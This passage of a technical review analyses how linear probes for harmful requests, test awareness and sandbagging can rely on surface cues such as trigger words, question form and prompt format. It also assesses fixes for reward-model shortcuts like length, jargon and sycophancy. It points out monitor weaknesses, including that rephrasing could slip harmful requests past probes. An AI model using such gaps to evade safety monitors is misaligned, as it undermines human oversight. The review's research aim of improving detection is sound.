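| Llama-3.1-70B, ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 5.4% | 0.5% | 0.4% |

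The worst probe, on Gemma-3-27b, flagged none of the HarmBench prompts, so its accuracy fell by 99 points. Some accuracy drops on Dolly were as small as 4 points, though Wang and colleagues describe the range as 15 to 99. In 9 of the 14 combinations of model and training set, the probe flagged a larger share of the harmless Dolly prompts than of the harmful HarmBench ones.

These are failures at one particular threshold. Suppose a probe flags every prompt with a score above 0 and gives two harmful prompts −1 and −2 and two harmless ones −3 and −4. It misses both harmful prompts, but its AUROC is 1, and lowering the threshold to −2.5 would make it perfect. The shares in the table don't show whether something like this happened. For the last row, they are compatible with any AUROC on Dolly and HarmBench from about 0.005 to 0.95. At the upper end, the only misrankings are pairings of a flagged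 harmless prompt with an unflagged harmful one:

1 − 0.054 × 0.995 ≈ 0.95

Reporting the AUROC between Dolly and HarmBench would have settled how much of the collapse a new threshold could repair.

For comparison, Wang and colleagues trained naive Bayes classifiers, which add up how strongly each word or short phrase indicates a class. Most scored over 95% on held-out prompts from the training collections, and the lowest scored 84%. Words alone could therefore account for most of the probes' success. Checking whether the two kinds of classifier make the same mistakes on HarmBench would give better evidence of what the probes use.

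### Questions against commands

The training collections may also differ in grammar. Alpaca consists largely of commands, such as "Give three tips for staying healthy", whereas BeaverTailsEval and ForbiddenQuestions consist largely of questions. A probe could do well in training by treating questions as harmful. AdvBench and HarmBench consist mostly of commands, so that rule would miss nearly all of their harmful requests. Wang and colleagues don't raise this possibility, but it would explain scores near zero better than reliance on trigger words would, because harmful commands contain many alarming words.

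The explanation is more plausible because the probe reads the last token, which is often a question mark in a question and a full stop in a command. Probes trained with BeaverTailsEval already had a held-out accuracy of 94% to 98% at the first layer, where the last token's representation can contain little information from the rest of the prompt.

Grammar can't be the whole explanation, though. Dolly contains many harmless questions, and the probes flagged only 5% to 21% of its prompts. In the simplest case, a probe uses only two cues, question form and alarming subject. Harmful questions have both cues and harmless commands have neither, so if the threshold lies halfway between these classes, a probe that misses harmful commands must flag harmless questions. The Dolly results don't show this pattern, so the probes presumably also used other differences between the collections. Adding harmful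 commands and harmless questions to the training data would show how much of the failure grammar causes.

### From "bomb" to "bread"

A second experiment mostly avoids this problem, because several of its training sets contrast harmful commands with harmless ones. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the dangerous words in harmful prompts with innocent ones and keep the sentence structure, so "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". They then had GPT-4o paraphrase these harmless versions, which also removed the original phrasing. The table shows the accuracy of probes trained on Alpaca and AdvBench.

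| Language model | Original data | Harmless rewrites | Rewrites after paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |

The correct label for both kinds of rewrite is "harmless", so an accuracy of 24.4% means the probe flagged about three quarters of the requests for things like bread. Across all models and datasets, the probes flagged between 63% and 92% of the rewrites. Logistic regression and a small neural network did little better than the support vector machine.

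The paper is unclear about which label counts as correct for the rewrites. Its prediction that a probe that understood harm would do worse on them, and a caption crediting the probes with high accuracy on malicious content, both suggest that the correct label is "harmful". An accuracy of 24.4% would then mean that the probe recognised most of the rewrites as harmless, which would be a success. But the paraphrasing experiment shows that the correct label is "benign", because there Wang and colleagues describe a high score as correctly identifying benign text.

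Removing the dangerous words usually didn't change the probes' classification, which is good evidence that the probes depend on something other than those words. Wang and colleagues attribute the remaining effect to instructional patterns, the way harmful prompts phrase and structure a request. The recovery after paraphrasing supports this, but the experiment lacks a control in which the original harmful prompts are paraphrased in the same way. If the probes had classified those as harmless too, it would have shown that rephrasing is enough to get a harmful request past them, and that the high scores on paraphrased rewrites came from a tendency to classify any unfamiliar phrasing as harmless. Some rewrites are also odd English, and one of the examples given to GPT-4o turns "launder money" into "lauder clothes", so the probes may have been responding partly to that oddness.

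Trigger words seem to matter too. The probes wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of the safe prompts in XSTest, such as the one about killing a Python process. However, XSTest consists mainly of questions, and a probe trained on harmful questions and harmless commands might flag a prompt just for being a question. Separating the two explanations requires a comparison set of harmless questions without trigger words.

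The language models themselves did much better. When Wang and colleagues asked three of them directly whether each prompt was harmful, the models answered 96.5% to 100% correctly on Alpaca, Dolly, AdvBench and HarmBench. Nobody had trained them on the differences between these datasets for this purpose, so their answers are better evidence of an ability to identify harmful prompts than the probes' held-out accuracy is. The failures on HarmBench therefore come from what the probes learned, since the models could identify the harmful prompts.

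### When deleting words reverses the ranking

*The Illusion of Intent*, an ICML 2026 paper, reports a more extreme effect in probes for malicious intent. The probes' AUROC fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 after the researchers removed the words that best predicted the label. They conclude that such probes work as sophisticated keyword counters.

An AUROC this far below 0.5 means that the ranking is reversed. For example, reversing the sign of every score would raise an AUROC of 0.08 to 0.92. The scores on the remaining text therefore still separate the two classes very well.

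To get a reversal, the probe must give a negative weight to some feature of the malicious prompts other than the deleted words. The deletion may also have removed the intent itself, since "How do I steal a car?" no longer asks for anything clearly malicious without "steal", but that would only make a probe that tracked intent perfectly drop to about 0.5. Suppose instead that a probe adds 5 points for a keyword and subtracts 1 for the other feature. Malicious prompts would score 4 before the deletion and −1 after it, while harmless prompts with neither would stay at 0.

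If malicious prompts lost more words than harmless ones, the probe could even have been reacting to a feature that the deletion created, which a comparison edit would reveal. The reversal shows that the probe relied heavily on the deleted words, but an AUROC of 0.08 doesn't measure how much more it relied on them than a probe whose AUROC drops to 0.5.

The paper's other test compares intact malicious and harmless prompts that share a vocabulary but differ in intent. Standard probes performed poorly on this test too.

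*Linear probes rely on textual evidence* tested probes for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), sycophancy and bias. Filtering out text that gave the behaviour away, such as a system prompt or the model's written reasoning, lowered AUROC by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting. A probe can detect a system prompt's instruction to underperform without detecting anything about the behaviour itself. Such a probe would still be useful when a model's plans appear in its written output, but less useful when the text contains no such clues. Those cases are the main reason for wanting to look inside a model.

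### Cues in the test set

The probes discussed so far learned cues from their training data, but a cue can also inflate a probe's score when it appears only in the test data. For some probes, researchers subtract the mean hidden state of one class of prompts from that of the other, then apply the resulting direction to a different test set.

*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) examined directions meant to show whether a language model recognises that it is being tested. The usual test set has 400 items and labels multiple-choice questions about language models as "testing" and real user requests as "deployment". A bag-of-words classifier with 725 features separated the two with an AUROC of 0.993. Words such as "choice" and "choices" pointed to testing, and "write" and "message" to deployment. Length alone gave an AUROC of 0.595, and classifiers trained on shuffled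 labels averaged 0.515.

The bag-of-words classifier's 0.993 means that any direction related to the format of a prompt can separate the classes, whether or not it has to do with testing. Noël acknowledges that it doesn't mean a text classifier beats the probe, because the classifier was trained on labelled items from the same test set and the directions were not.

To see how well such a direction can do, he rebuilt the directions from a 2026 study by Manek without their content. The original calculation uses 204 questions, each with two versions that differ in the answer letter. It averages the differences between their hidden states:

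d = (1/204) Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ)

Noël gave each difference a random plus or minus sign before averaging. The resulting directions came from the same prompts and an otherwise identical procedure, but they no longer represented a consistent contrast between the two kinds of answer. They still reached 70% to 116% of the published scores.

The scoring method contributes to this. The published score is the largest distance between the AUROC and 0.5 at any layer, so an AUROC of 0.31 counts as much as one of 0.69, and a random direction can score high by chance at any layer. For Qwen2.5-7B, the published score of 0.190 was below the average for content-free directions, which was 0.220 or 0.203 depending on the prompt layout. An AUROC of 0.5 is therefore too low a baseline, as in Yen's test with random directions.

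The direction also depends on the wording of the prompts that define it. Noël wrote six ways of presenting a task as a test and six ways of presenting it as ordinary use, and combined them into 36 pairs. Directions from different pairs had a cosine similarity of 0.37, compared with 0.9995 for directions from the same pair on different tasks. Across four sizes of Qwen2.5, the score rose with model size for 21 pairs and fell for 15, so a researcher who used only one pair could have found either trend. These results don't show that language models fail to notice tests, and Noël doesn't claim that they do.

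Format can also stand in for a concept when each class comes from a different dataset. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) studied probes that classify a problem as deductive, inductive or abductive (reasoning to the best explanation). The problems came from three datasets: LogiQA, ARC and αNLI. The paper checks for a format cue in four stages:

1. Train the same kind of probe to predict which dataset a problem came from. If it is about as accurate as the probe for reasoning mode, the accuracy figures can't tell the two apart.
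2. Train a probe to predict the number of answer options.
3. Repeat the original test on LogiQA and ARC only, since both have four options.
4. Predict the hidden states from format features, such as the dataset and the number of options, and subtract the prediction. Then train new probes on what is left.

If every deductive problem comes from one dataset, every inductive one from another, and so on, the last stage can't separate reasoning mode from format. The prediction in stage 4 then includes the average hidden state for each mode, and subtracting it removes nearly everything a linear probe could use, including any real representation of the mode. Accuracy at chance therefore wouldn't show that the language model ignores the mode. Testing that would require several datasets for each mode, or problems of different modes in the same format.

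### Probes that did better than keywords

*Structured but Silent* (Choo, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that held up better against misleading words. The probes predict three labels for a request to an AI agent with access to tools: whether it needs outside information, whether it needs calculation or other processing, and whether it changes something, such as a booking. Guessing would get all three right 12.5% of the time.

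In 220 requests written for testing, the wording suggests a wrong label. One mentions a report titled "Current Stock" that lists 44 USB-C cables, and asks how many cables it lists. The title suggests a search of live inventory, but the answer is in the request. The table compares a probe on Llama 3.1 8B with three classifiers that use only the text. All four learned from the same 1,600 requests.

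| Classifier | All three labels right, main test | All three labels right, misleading requests |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on hidden states | 94.02% | 60.45% |
| Bag of words | 83.26% | 38.64% |
| Words and character sequences | 85.98% | 35.91% |
| Sentence embeddings | 84.13% | 37.27% |

The probe lost 34 points and the bag-of-words classifier lost 45. On three other language models, probes scored 58% to 62% on the misleading requests, so the advantage isn't specific to Llama. The probes clearly use something that these text classifiers lack, but misleading words still affect them.

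The results differed across the three labels. On requests that targeted the third label, whether something changes, the probe was right 97% of the time and the bag of words 79%. The labelling rules tie this label to the explicit verb, so "find a hotel" is labelled as changing nothing even if the user intends to book one. The probe therefore did best on the label closest to a property of the words. On the need for processing, the probe was right 67% of the time and the bag of words 44%. A score below chance is expected when the cues suggest the wrong label. Choo and colleagues had language models write and screen the misleading requests, and describe the set as a targeted stress test.

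In *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, Popovič and Färber (2026) trained probes to tell apart 16 factual relations, such as "crosses" between a bridge and a river. The probes read the outputs of individual attention heads just before the second name in a sentence. Each output is a sum over earlier tokens, so the probe's score splits exactly into a contribution from each token.

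Popovič and Färber also calculated which tokens were typical of each relation's training examples. The rank correlation between a token's contribution and its typicality averaged only 0.10 to 0.12. Only 5% to 8% of the probes' errors fitted a lexical shortcut, meaning that the contributions closely followed the typical words of the wrong relation. They conclude that word cues may contribute but aren't the main factor.

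This is weaker evidence than a change to the text would be. Each relation had only five training examples, so the measure of typical words is noisy, and noise lowers a correlation. A shortcut usually gives the right answer on this kind of test, so counting errors misses the cases where it worked. Tokens typical of the predicted relation made up 48% to 49% of the positive contributions, but it is hard to say whether that is a lot without knowing what share of all tokens were typical. The analysis also doesn't distinguish typical words that are good evidence, such as "crosses", which states the relation, from words like "bridge", which only tends to accompany it.

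### Alarming words in harmless requests

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) is a counterpart, for harmful requests, to the work of Wang and colleagues. Tsatsos trained probes on XSTest itself, where harmless and harmful prompts contain the same alarming words. Each test held out a whole group of prompts, such as those that use "kill" in a harmless sense and their harmful counterparts. The probes averaged the hidden states of the last eight tokens.

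He then tested the probes on OR-Bench, a benchmark of requests that language models may refuse unnecessarily. It contains 1,319 prompts that sound harmful but aren't, according to its moderation labels, and 655 toxic ones. The table gives the results for four language models. The fourth column uses the probe's default threshold, and the last column uses a threshold that catches 90% of the harmful XSTest prompts.

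| Classifier | AUROC on XSTest | AUROC on OR-Bench | Harmless OR-Bench prompts flagged | Toxic OR-Bench prompts caught, XSTest threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.747 | 29% | 19% |
| Probe, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.669 | 35% | 22% |
| Probe, Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.702 | 42% | 22% |
| Probe, Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.840 | 29% | 34% |
| Best text-only classifier | 0.728 | 0.640 | – | – |

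On XSTest, the probes beat the best text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20. The hidden states therefore contain a direction that separates most questions like "How can I kill a Python process?" from "How can I kill a person?" The probes of Wang and colleagues raised many false alarms on XSTest. Alarming words appeared almost entirely under one label in their training data, so training did little to favor this direction.

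Some of the advantage may come from similarity between words, which the text-only classifier can't use for words missing from its few hundred training prompts. A probe on averaged input embeddings would show how much this contributes.

On OR-Bench, the advantage shrank to between 0.03 and 0.20, and for Llama the uncertainty intervals of the two classifiers overlap. The probes flagged only 0% to 3% of ordinary Alpaca instructions, so they don't simply flag anything unfamiliar. Tsatsos infers that they partly detect the appearance of harm. That seems right, although some of OR-Bench's labels may be wrong because they come from its automated moderation rather than an independent judgment of each prompt.

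These results distinguish a bad ranking from a bad threshold, which the near-zero scores on HarmBench do not. The Llama probe's AUROC of 0.669 means that it scores the harmless prompt higher in about a third of pairs of toxic and harmless prompts. Changing the threshold cannot correct this ranking, and raising it would reduce the 35% false-alarm rate only by letting more toxic prompts through.

The last column also shows a threshold failure. At the default threshold, the probes caught 59% to 81% of the toxic prompts. With the threshold from XSTest, they caught only 19% to 34%, though the ranking was the same. Tsatsos points out that toxic OR-Bench prompts get lower scores than harmful XSTest prompts, and recommends setting a new threshold for each dataset. The probes were also trained on those XSTest prompts, and a probe usually gives its training examples more extreme scores than new ones.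 A threshold based on held-out XSTest prompts would probably have been lower and caught more toxic prompts.

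## Whether changes to training remove the reliance

Researchers have tried to remove suspected shortcuts from reward models by changing the training data, the loss or the hidden states that the classifier reads. The results are encouraging for cues that someone has already identified, but they provide little evidence about other cues.

### Adding pairs that penalise a cue

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, examined five features of responses: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, GPT-4o rewrote answers to have more of it, then rewrote those versions to have less. The test compares the two rewrites, so the rewriter's own style mostly cancels out. Three people judged each of 100 such pairs per feature. The researchers used two measures:

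- **Skew** is the share of pairs in which the reward model prefers the version with more of the feature.
- **Miscalibration** is the share of pairs in which the reward model disagrees with the majority of the human judges.

A reward model can have the same skew as people and still be badly miscalibrated. If the model and people each prefer the jargon version in half of the pairs, but never in the same pairs, their skew is identical and miscalibration is 100%.

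The four reward models tested had 2 to 27 billion parameters and were all trained on the Skywork preference dataset. They scored the longer version higher in 60.1% of pairs, while people preferred it in 33.7%. For the jargon version, the rates were 47.5% for the models and 20.9% for people. The models scored lists higher about as often as people preferred them. Miscalibration averaged 39.4% over the five features.

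On the rewritten pairs, the features had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a strong reward model's. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe the features as nearly three times more predictive of the models' preferences, but this ignores the signs. On average, people were slightly less likely to choose responses with more of a feature, while the reward model was more likely to choose them.

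The training data explain part of this. In a sample of 2,500 Skywork pairs, when only one response contained jargon, it was the chosen one 54.4% of the time. For lists, the figure was 65.5%. The reward models' 47.5% for jargon is closer to the training labels than to the new judges' 20.9%, so some of the miscalibration may be a disagreement between two sets of annotators. (The comparison is rough, because ordinary pairs also differ in other ways.)

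To repair the models, the researchers asked GPT-4o to add the feature to the rejected response in training pairs where neither response had it. They then fine-tuned the reward models on 500 to 1,000 of these pairs per feature, mixing in some ordinary pairs for the list and jargon features. Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Accuracy on RewardBench hardly changed. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

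| Feature | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration | 95% interval for miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to +11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to +18.7 |
| Lists | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to +14.9 |

Only vagueness and jargon clearly improved. The intervals are probably too wide, because they treat the results before and after training as separate samples, although both used the same test pairs.

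The design of the new pairs may explain the mixed results. The added feature always appears in the rejected response, so it predicts rejection perfectly. Gardner and colleagues' formula gives a z-statistic of about 32 for a feature that appears in 1,000 responses, all rejected. A reward model can fit these pairs by scoring anything vague lower, without learning when vagueness matters.

A short calculation suggests that something like this happened. Suppose training makes the reward model switch to the plainer version in a share d of all pairs, and people prefer the version with more of the feature in a share p. If the switched pairs are typical, each switch creates an agreement with probability 1 − p and destroys one with probability p, so

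fall in miscalibration = d(1 − 2p)

The researchers also trained models against length, jargon and vagueness together. The skew for jargon fell from 47.5% to about 23%. With p = 0.209, the formula predicts a 14-point fall in miscalibration, and the measured fall was 15.1 points. The skew for length fell from 60.1% to 45.2%, for which the formula predicts a 4.9-point fall, and the measured fall was 3.6 points. The training therefore seems to have reduced the reward models' general preference for jargon and length, rather than improved their ability to distinguish when these features help. When p is above 0.5, as it is for lists, the formula predicts that lowering the skew will increase disagreement.

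### Training on ties

Ties teach a reward model to ignore a cue instead of disliking it. A tie is a pair of equally good responses that differ only in the cue, with each response equally likely to be marked as chosen. If m is the gap between their rewards, the average loss is

−½ ln σ(m) − ½ ln σ(−m)

The loss is 0.69 when the two rewards are equal and 1.13 when either response scores 2 points higher, so training pushes the gap between the rewards towards zero.

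An earlier ICML 2026 paper introduced tie training. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) study which ties are worth using. The gradient of the loss with respect to the reward gap m between the two responses is ½ tanh(m/2), which is zero when the model already scores them equally. They therefore train a model on ordinary preference pairs, measure its reward gap on every candidate tie, and keep the ties with the largest gaps. They then train a new model on the ordinary pairs plus these ties. Under a simplified statistical model of the ties, they prove that no other rule based on the gaps alone gives a larger expected reduction in reliance, at least for small amounts of tie training.

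They tested this by training Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with DPO on two tasks. In the first, the model recommends one of two hotels. The better hotel depends mainly on price, distance and star rating, but seven irrelevant fields, such as the building's age, also predict it in the training data. In the second, the safer of two responses is always preferred and usually contains more emojis. The ties swap the irrelevant hotel fields in the first task and remove the emojis in the second. Both test sets are cue-conflict tests.

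Accuracy was 92.1% on hotels and 68.4% on emojis with 500 ties selected by reward gap, compared with 74.6% and 59.3% with 500 random ties. Selection clearly helps, but the 68.4% doesn't show how much the model still relies on emojis, because a small model may also have trouble judging which response is safer. A test with all emojis removed would show whether it does.

Ties also require an edit that changes the cue without changing the answer's quality. This is easy for emojis but hard for jargon, since replacing a technical term can make an answer less precise. Moya and colleagues leave open how to construct reliable ties.

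### Penalising correlations with listed features

Ye and colleagues keep the preference pairs and change the loss. They measure several suspected shortcut features in every response and add two terms to the Bradley–Terry loss. For one pair, it becomes

−ln σ(r⁺ − r⁻ − λ₁K) + λ₂ Σ ρⱼ²

where r⁺ and r⁻ are the rewards of the chosen and rejected responses. The correlation ρⱼ is between the reward and feature j across a batch of responses, so the last term penalises any reward that rises or falls with a listed feature. K measures how similar the two responses are on these features, from 0 to 1. Subtracting λ₁K asks for a slightly larger reward gap on pairs that the features can't separate.

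K must have a small effect, because λ₁ is never above 0.1. At a reward gap of zero, K raises the factor that scales a pair's gradient from 0.5 to at most 0.525. Any large change in the reward model is therefore more likely to come from the correlation penalty.

The features include length, variety of vocabulary, and GPT-4o's ratings of tone, sycophancy, creativity and helpfulness. Including helpfulness is odd because, if the penalty treats it like the other features, it discourages a link between the reward and one of the properties that a reward model is supposed to measure.

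On RM-Bench, a benchmark that varies the style of responses, an ordinary reward model's scores correlated strongly with length and noticeably with tone and sycophancy. The new loss brought all three correlations near zero, as intended. The method also scored 87.8% on RewardBench, compared with 84.7% for an ordinary reward model built on the same language model and data collection.

On RM-Bench, however, Ye and colleagues' model still seems to depend heavily on style. The better response has the more elaborate style at the Easy level, and the worse one does at the Hard level, so a reward model that ignored style would do about equally well on both. Their model scored 90.6% on Easy and 46.9% on Hard. One of the models they compare it with, URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B, had a smaller gap, scoring 84.0% and 53.0%.

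At least two explanations could reconcile this with the near-zero correlation for length. First, Markdown formatting is part of RM-Bench's elaborate style but isn't among the features they describe measuring. Second, the correlation pools responses to different prompts. If prompts with long answers tend to get low rewards, the overall correlation can be zero even when the longer response to each prompt scores higher.

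### Giving less weight to sensitive pairs

*DynaCF* uses its edits of the chosen response to decide how much each preference pair should count. The weight of a pair is

w = max(0.1, 1 − s)

where s is the average change in the reward gap under the edits, plus a penalty for edits that reverse the ranking. An average change of 0.9 points or more is enough to give a pair the minimum weight. The edits follow hand-written rules, such as removing Markdown. A filter rejects edits that lose too many of the original words, and edits to maths and code must also preserve every number.

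On Qwen3-4B, the method raised accuracy at RM-Bench's Hard level from 41.3% to 50.0%, while Easy accuracy stayed at about 91%. On Qwen3-8B, Hard accuracy rose from 49.8% to 54.4%. The gap between Easy and Hard accuracy shrank from 50 to 41 points for the smaller model and from 40.5 to 36 for the larger one. This comparison is cleaner than Ye and colleagues' because the baseline used the same data and language model. The method did reduce reliance on style, but most of the gap remains.

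The weights have to be updated as the model trains. Weights fixed before training lowered Hard accuracy to 38.5%, below that of the ordinary loss. The paper attributes this to the reward model not having learned the shortcuts yet, which makes its reactions to the edits misleading. Training on the edited responses as extra preference pairs lowered average accuracy over three benchmarks from 74.9% to between 73.8% and 74.4%, still above the 71.9% from the ordinary loss.

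Reweighting only works if there are some pairs where the cue doesn't predict which response was chosen. In the earlier dataset, every chosen response contains "yes", so if a model has learned the "yes" rule, editing that word would change its scores sharply on every pair. All pairs would get the same low weight, and none would train the model to use agreement instead of the word.

### Projecting out a direction

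Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, edit a finished reward model instead of retraining it. They collect texts with and without a cue, subtract the average hidden state of one group from that of the other, and scale the result to a vector p of length 1. Then they remove the part of each hidden state h that lies along p:

h′ = h − α(p·h)p

Setting α = 1 removes the hidden state's entire component along p. Because the edit applies to the last hidden state before the linear head, it gives exactly the same score as keeping the original hidden state and changing the head's weights to u − α(u·p)p.

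The study tested five reward models. It found a direction for uncertainty by comparing answers such as "The answer is 12" with the same answers introduced by an admission of doubt. Before the projection, expressing doubt about a correct answer lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6%. The projection reduced this effect in all five models. In three of them, it also made scores depend less on an answer's position among several options.

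One length test compared correct maths solutions averaging 171 words with wordier versions averaging 477. An older reward model scored the long versions higher. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove a bias towards length, penalised long versions so much that they sometimes scored short wrong answers above long correct ones. Projection narrowed the gap between short and long versions in both cases. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 was 70.1% before any edit and 69.3% to 70.1% afterwards.

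The length direction transferred to RewardBench 2, but not always helpfully. For the older model, the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.611 to 0.067. For Skywork-Llama-8B, which had undervalued long maths solutions, the correlation rose from 0.267 to 0.305. Fein and colleagues count this rise as the expected correction, but the change may also have strengthened an existing preference for length on the new data, unless the longer responses there deserved their higher scores.

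A full projection can also remove useful information. The researchers added low-, medium- or high-confidence labels to correct answers and measured whether a reward model preferred high confidence on questions it could answer. Full projection raised the correlation from 0.182 to 0.386 for Skywork-Qwen-8B but lowered it from 0.350 to 0.129 for Skywork-Llama-8B. Projection at half strength did no harm for Skywork-Llama-8B.

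Sycophancy was harder to remove. On questions that the reward models answered correctly without a hint, they favored a user's wrong suggestion 24% to 63% of the time. Projecting out a direction for agreement could not reduce this without making the models less likely to agree with correct suggestions or worsening them in some other way. Fein and colleagues infer that agreement overlaps with useful signals in the hidden states. They also consider sensitivity to the writing style of particular language models too complex for this kind of repair.

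### The same repairs for probes

Projecting out a direction and refitting a probe's weights is easy because the language model stays frozen. But the refitted probe can use another direction that carries the same cue.

Changing the training data is a more direct remedy. Tsatsos's probes, for example, were trained on harmless and harmful prompts that contained the same alarming words, though much of their advantage over text-only classifiers disappeared on a different benchmark.

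Another option is to add a "not applicable" class. A probe trained only on happy and sad texts doesn't have to distinguish a happy writer from the word "happy". Adding texts such as "'Happy' has five letters" under a third label would require it to. This would help only with the words in those texts, so a fair test would use emotion words that appear in none of the three classes.

### Cues that nobody has named

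Each of the reward-model repairs requires the developer to specify the cue in some form, and the tests mostly use the same cues.

| Repair | How the developer specifies the cue | What the test examines |
|---|---|---|
| Extra pairs, Bharadwaj and colleagues | An instruction to rewrite a response | New questions, with rewrites from the same instructions |
| Ties, Moya and colleagues | An edit that changes only the cue | The same cues, pointing the other way |
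| Correlation penalty, Ye and colleagues | A list of measurable features | New datasets, with correlations for three suspected features |
| Reweighting, *DynaCF* | Rules for editing style | New datasets, including style differences of the kind the rules edit |
| Projection, Fein and colleagues | Texts with and without the cue | New datasets, with the same biases |

These tests use new questions and datasets, which contain new words, so they show that a repair can work beyond its exact training examples. They don't show whether a model still relies on a cue that the developer overlooked. The closest evidence comes from RM-Bench, which varies Markdown. Ye and colleagues found that the gap between Easy and Hard remained large on that benchmark. A direct test would train a model against some cues and measure its reliance on others. Bharadwaj and colleagues could do this with their test pairs,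 but for the models trained against length, jargon and vagueness, they report skew only for those three features.

Reliance can move to the untreated cues. In Razin and colleagues' agreement data, the word "yes" and the lead-in "In my view, the answer is" both occur only in chosen responses. Suppose each contributes 2 points to a reward gap of 4. If a repair stops "yes" from contributing during training, the model can reach the same gap by increasing the lead-in's contribution to 4 points. It would then pass every test for reliance on "yes" without learning anything about agreement. Projection after training is safer in this respect. If the directions for the two cues are perpendicular, the lead-in still contributes only 2 points, which is now the whole gap.

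Fein and colleagues consider this kind of redirection a plausible reason why complex biases are hard to remove with simple fixes, since cues in preference data correlate with quality and with each other. In a related failure, the newer reward models penalize long answers, apparently because efforts to remove a preference for length reversed it.

An automated search such as UNMASK could add cues to the list, but only patterns it can express. Using an explicit reward model instead of an implicit one requires no list, though in Razin and colleagues' experiments it helped with reworded responses but not consistently with new domains.
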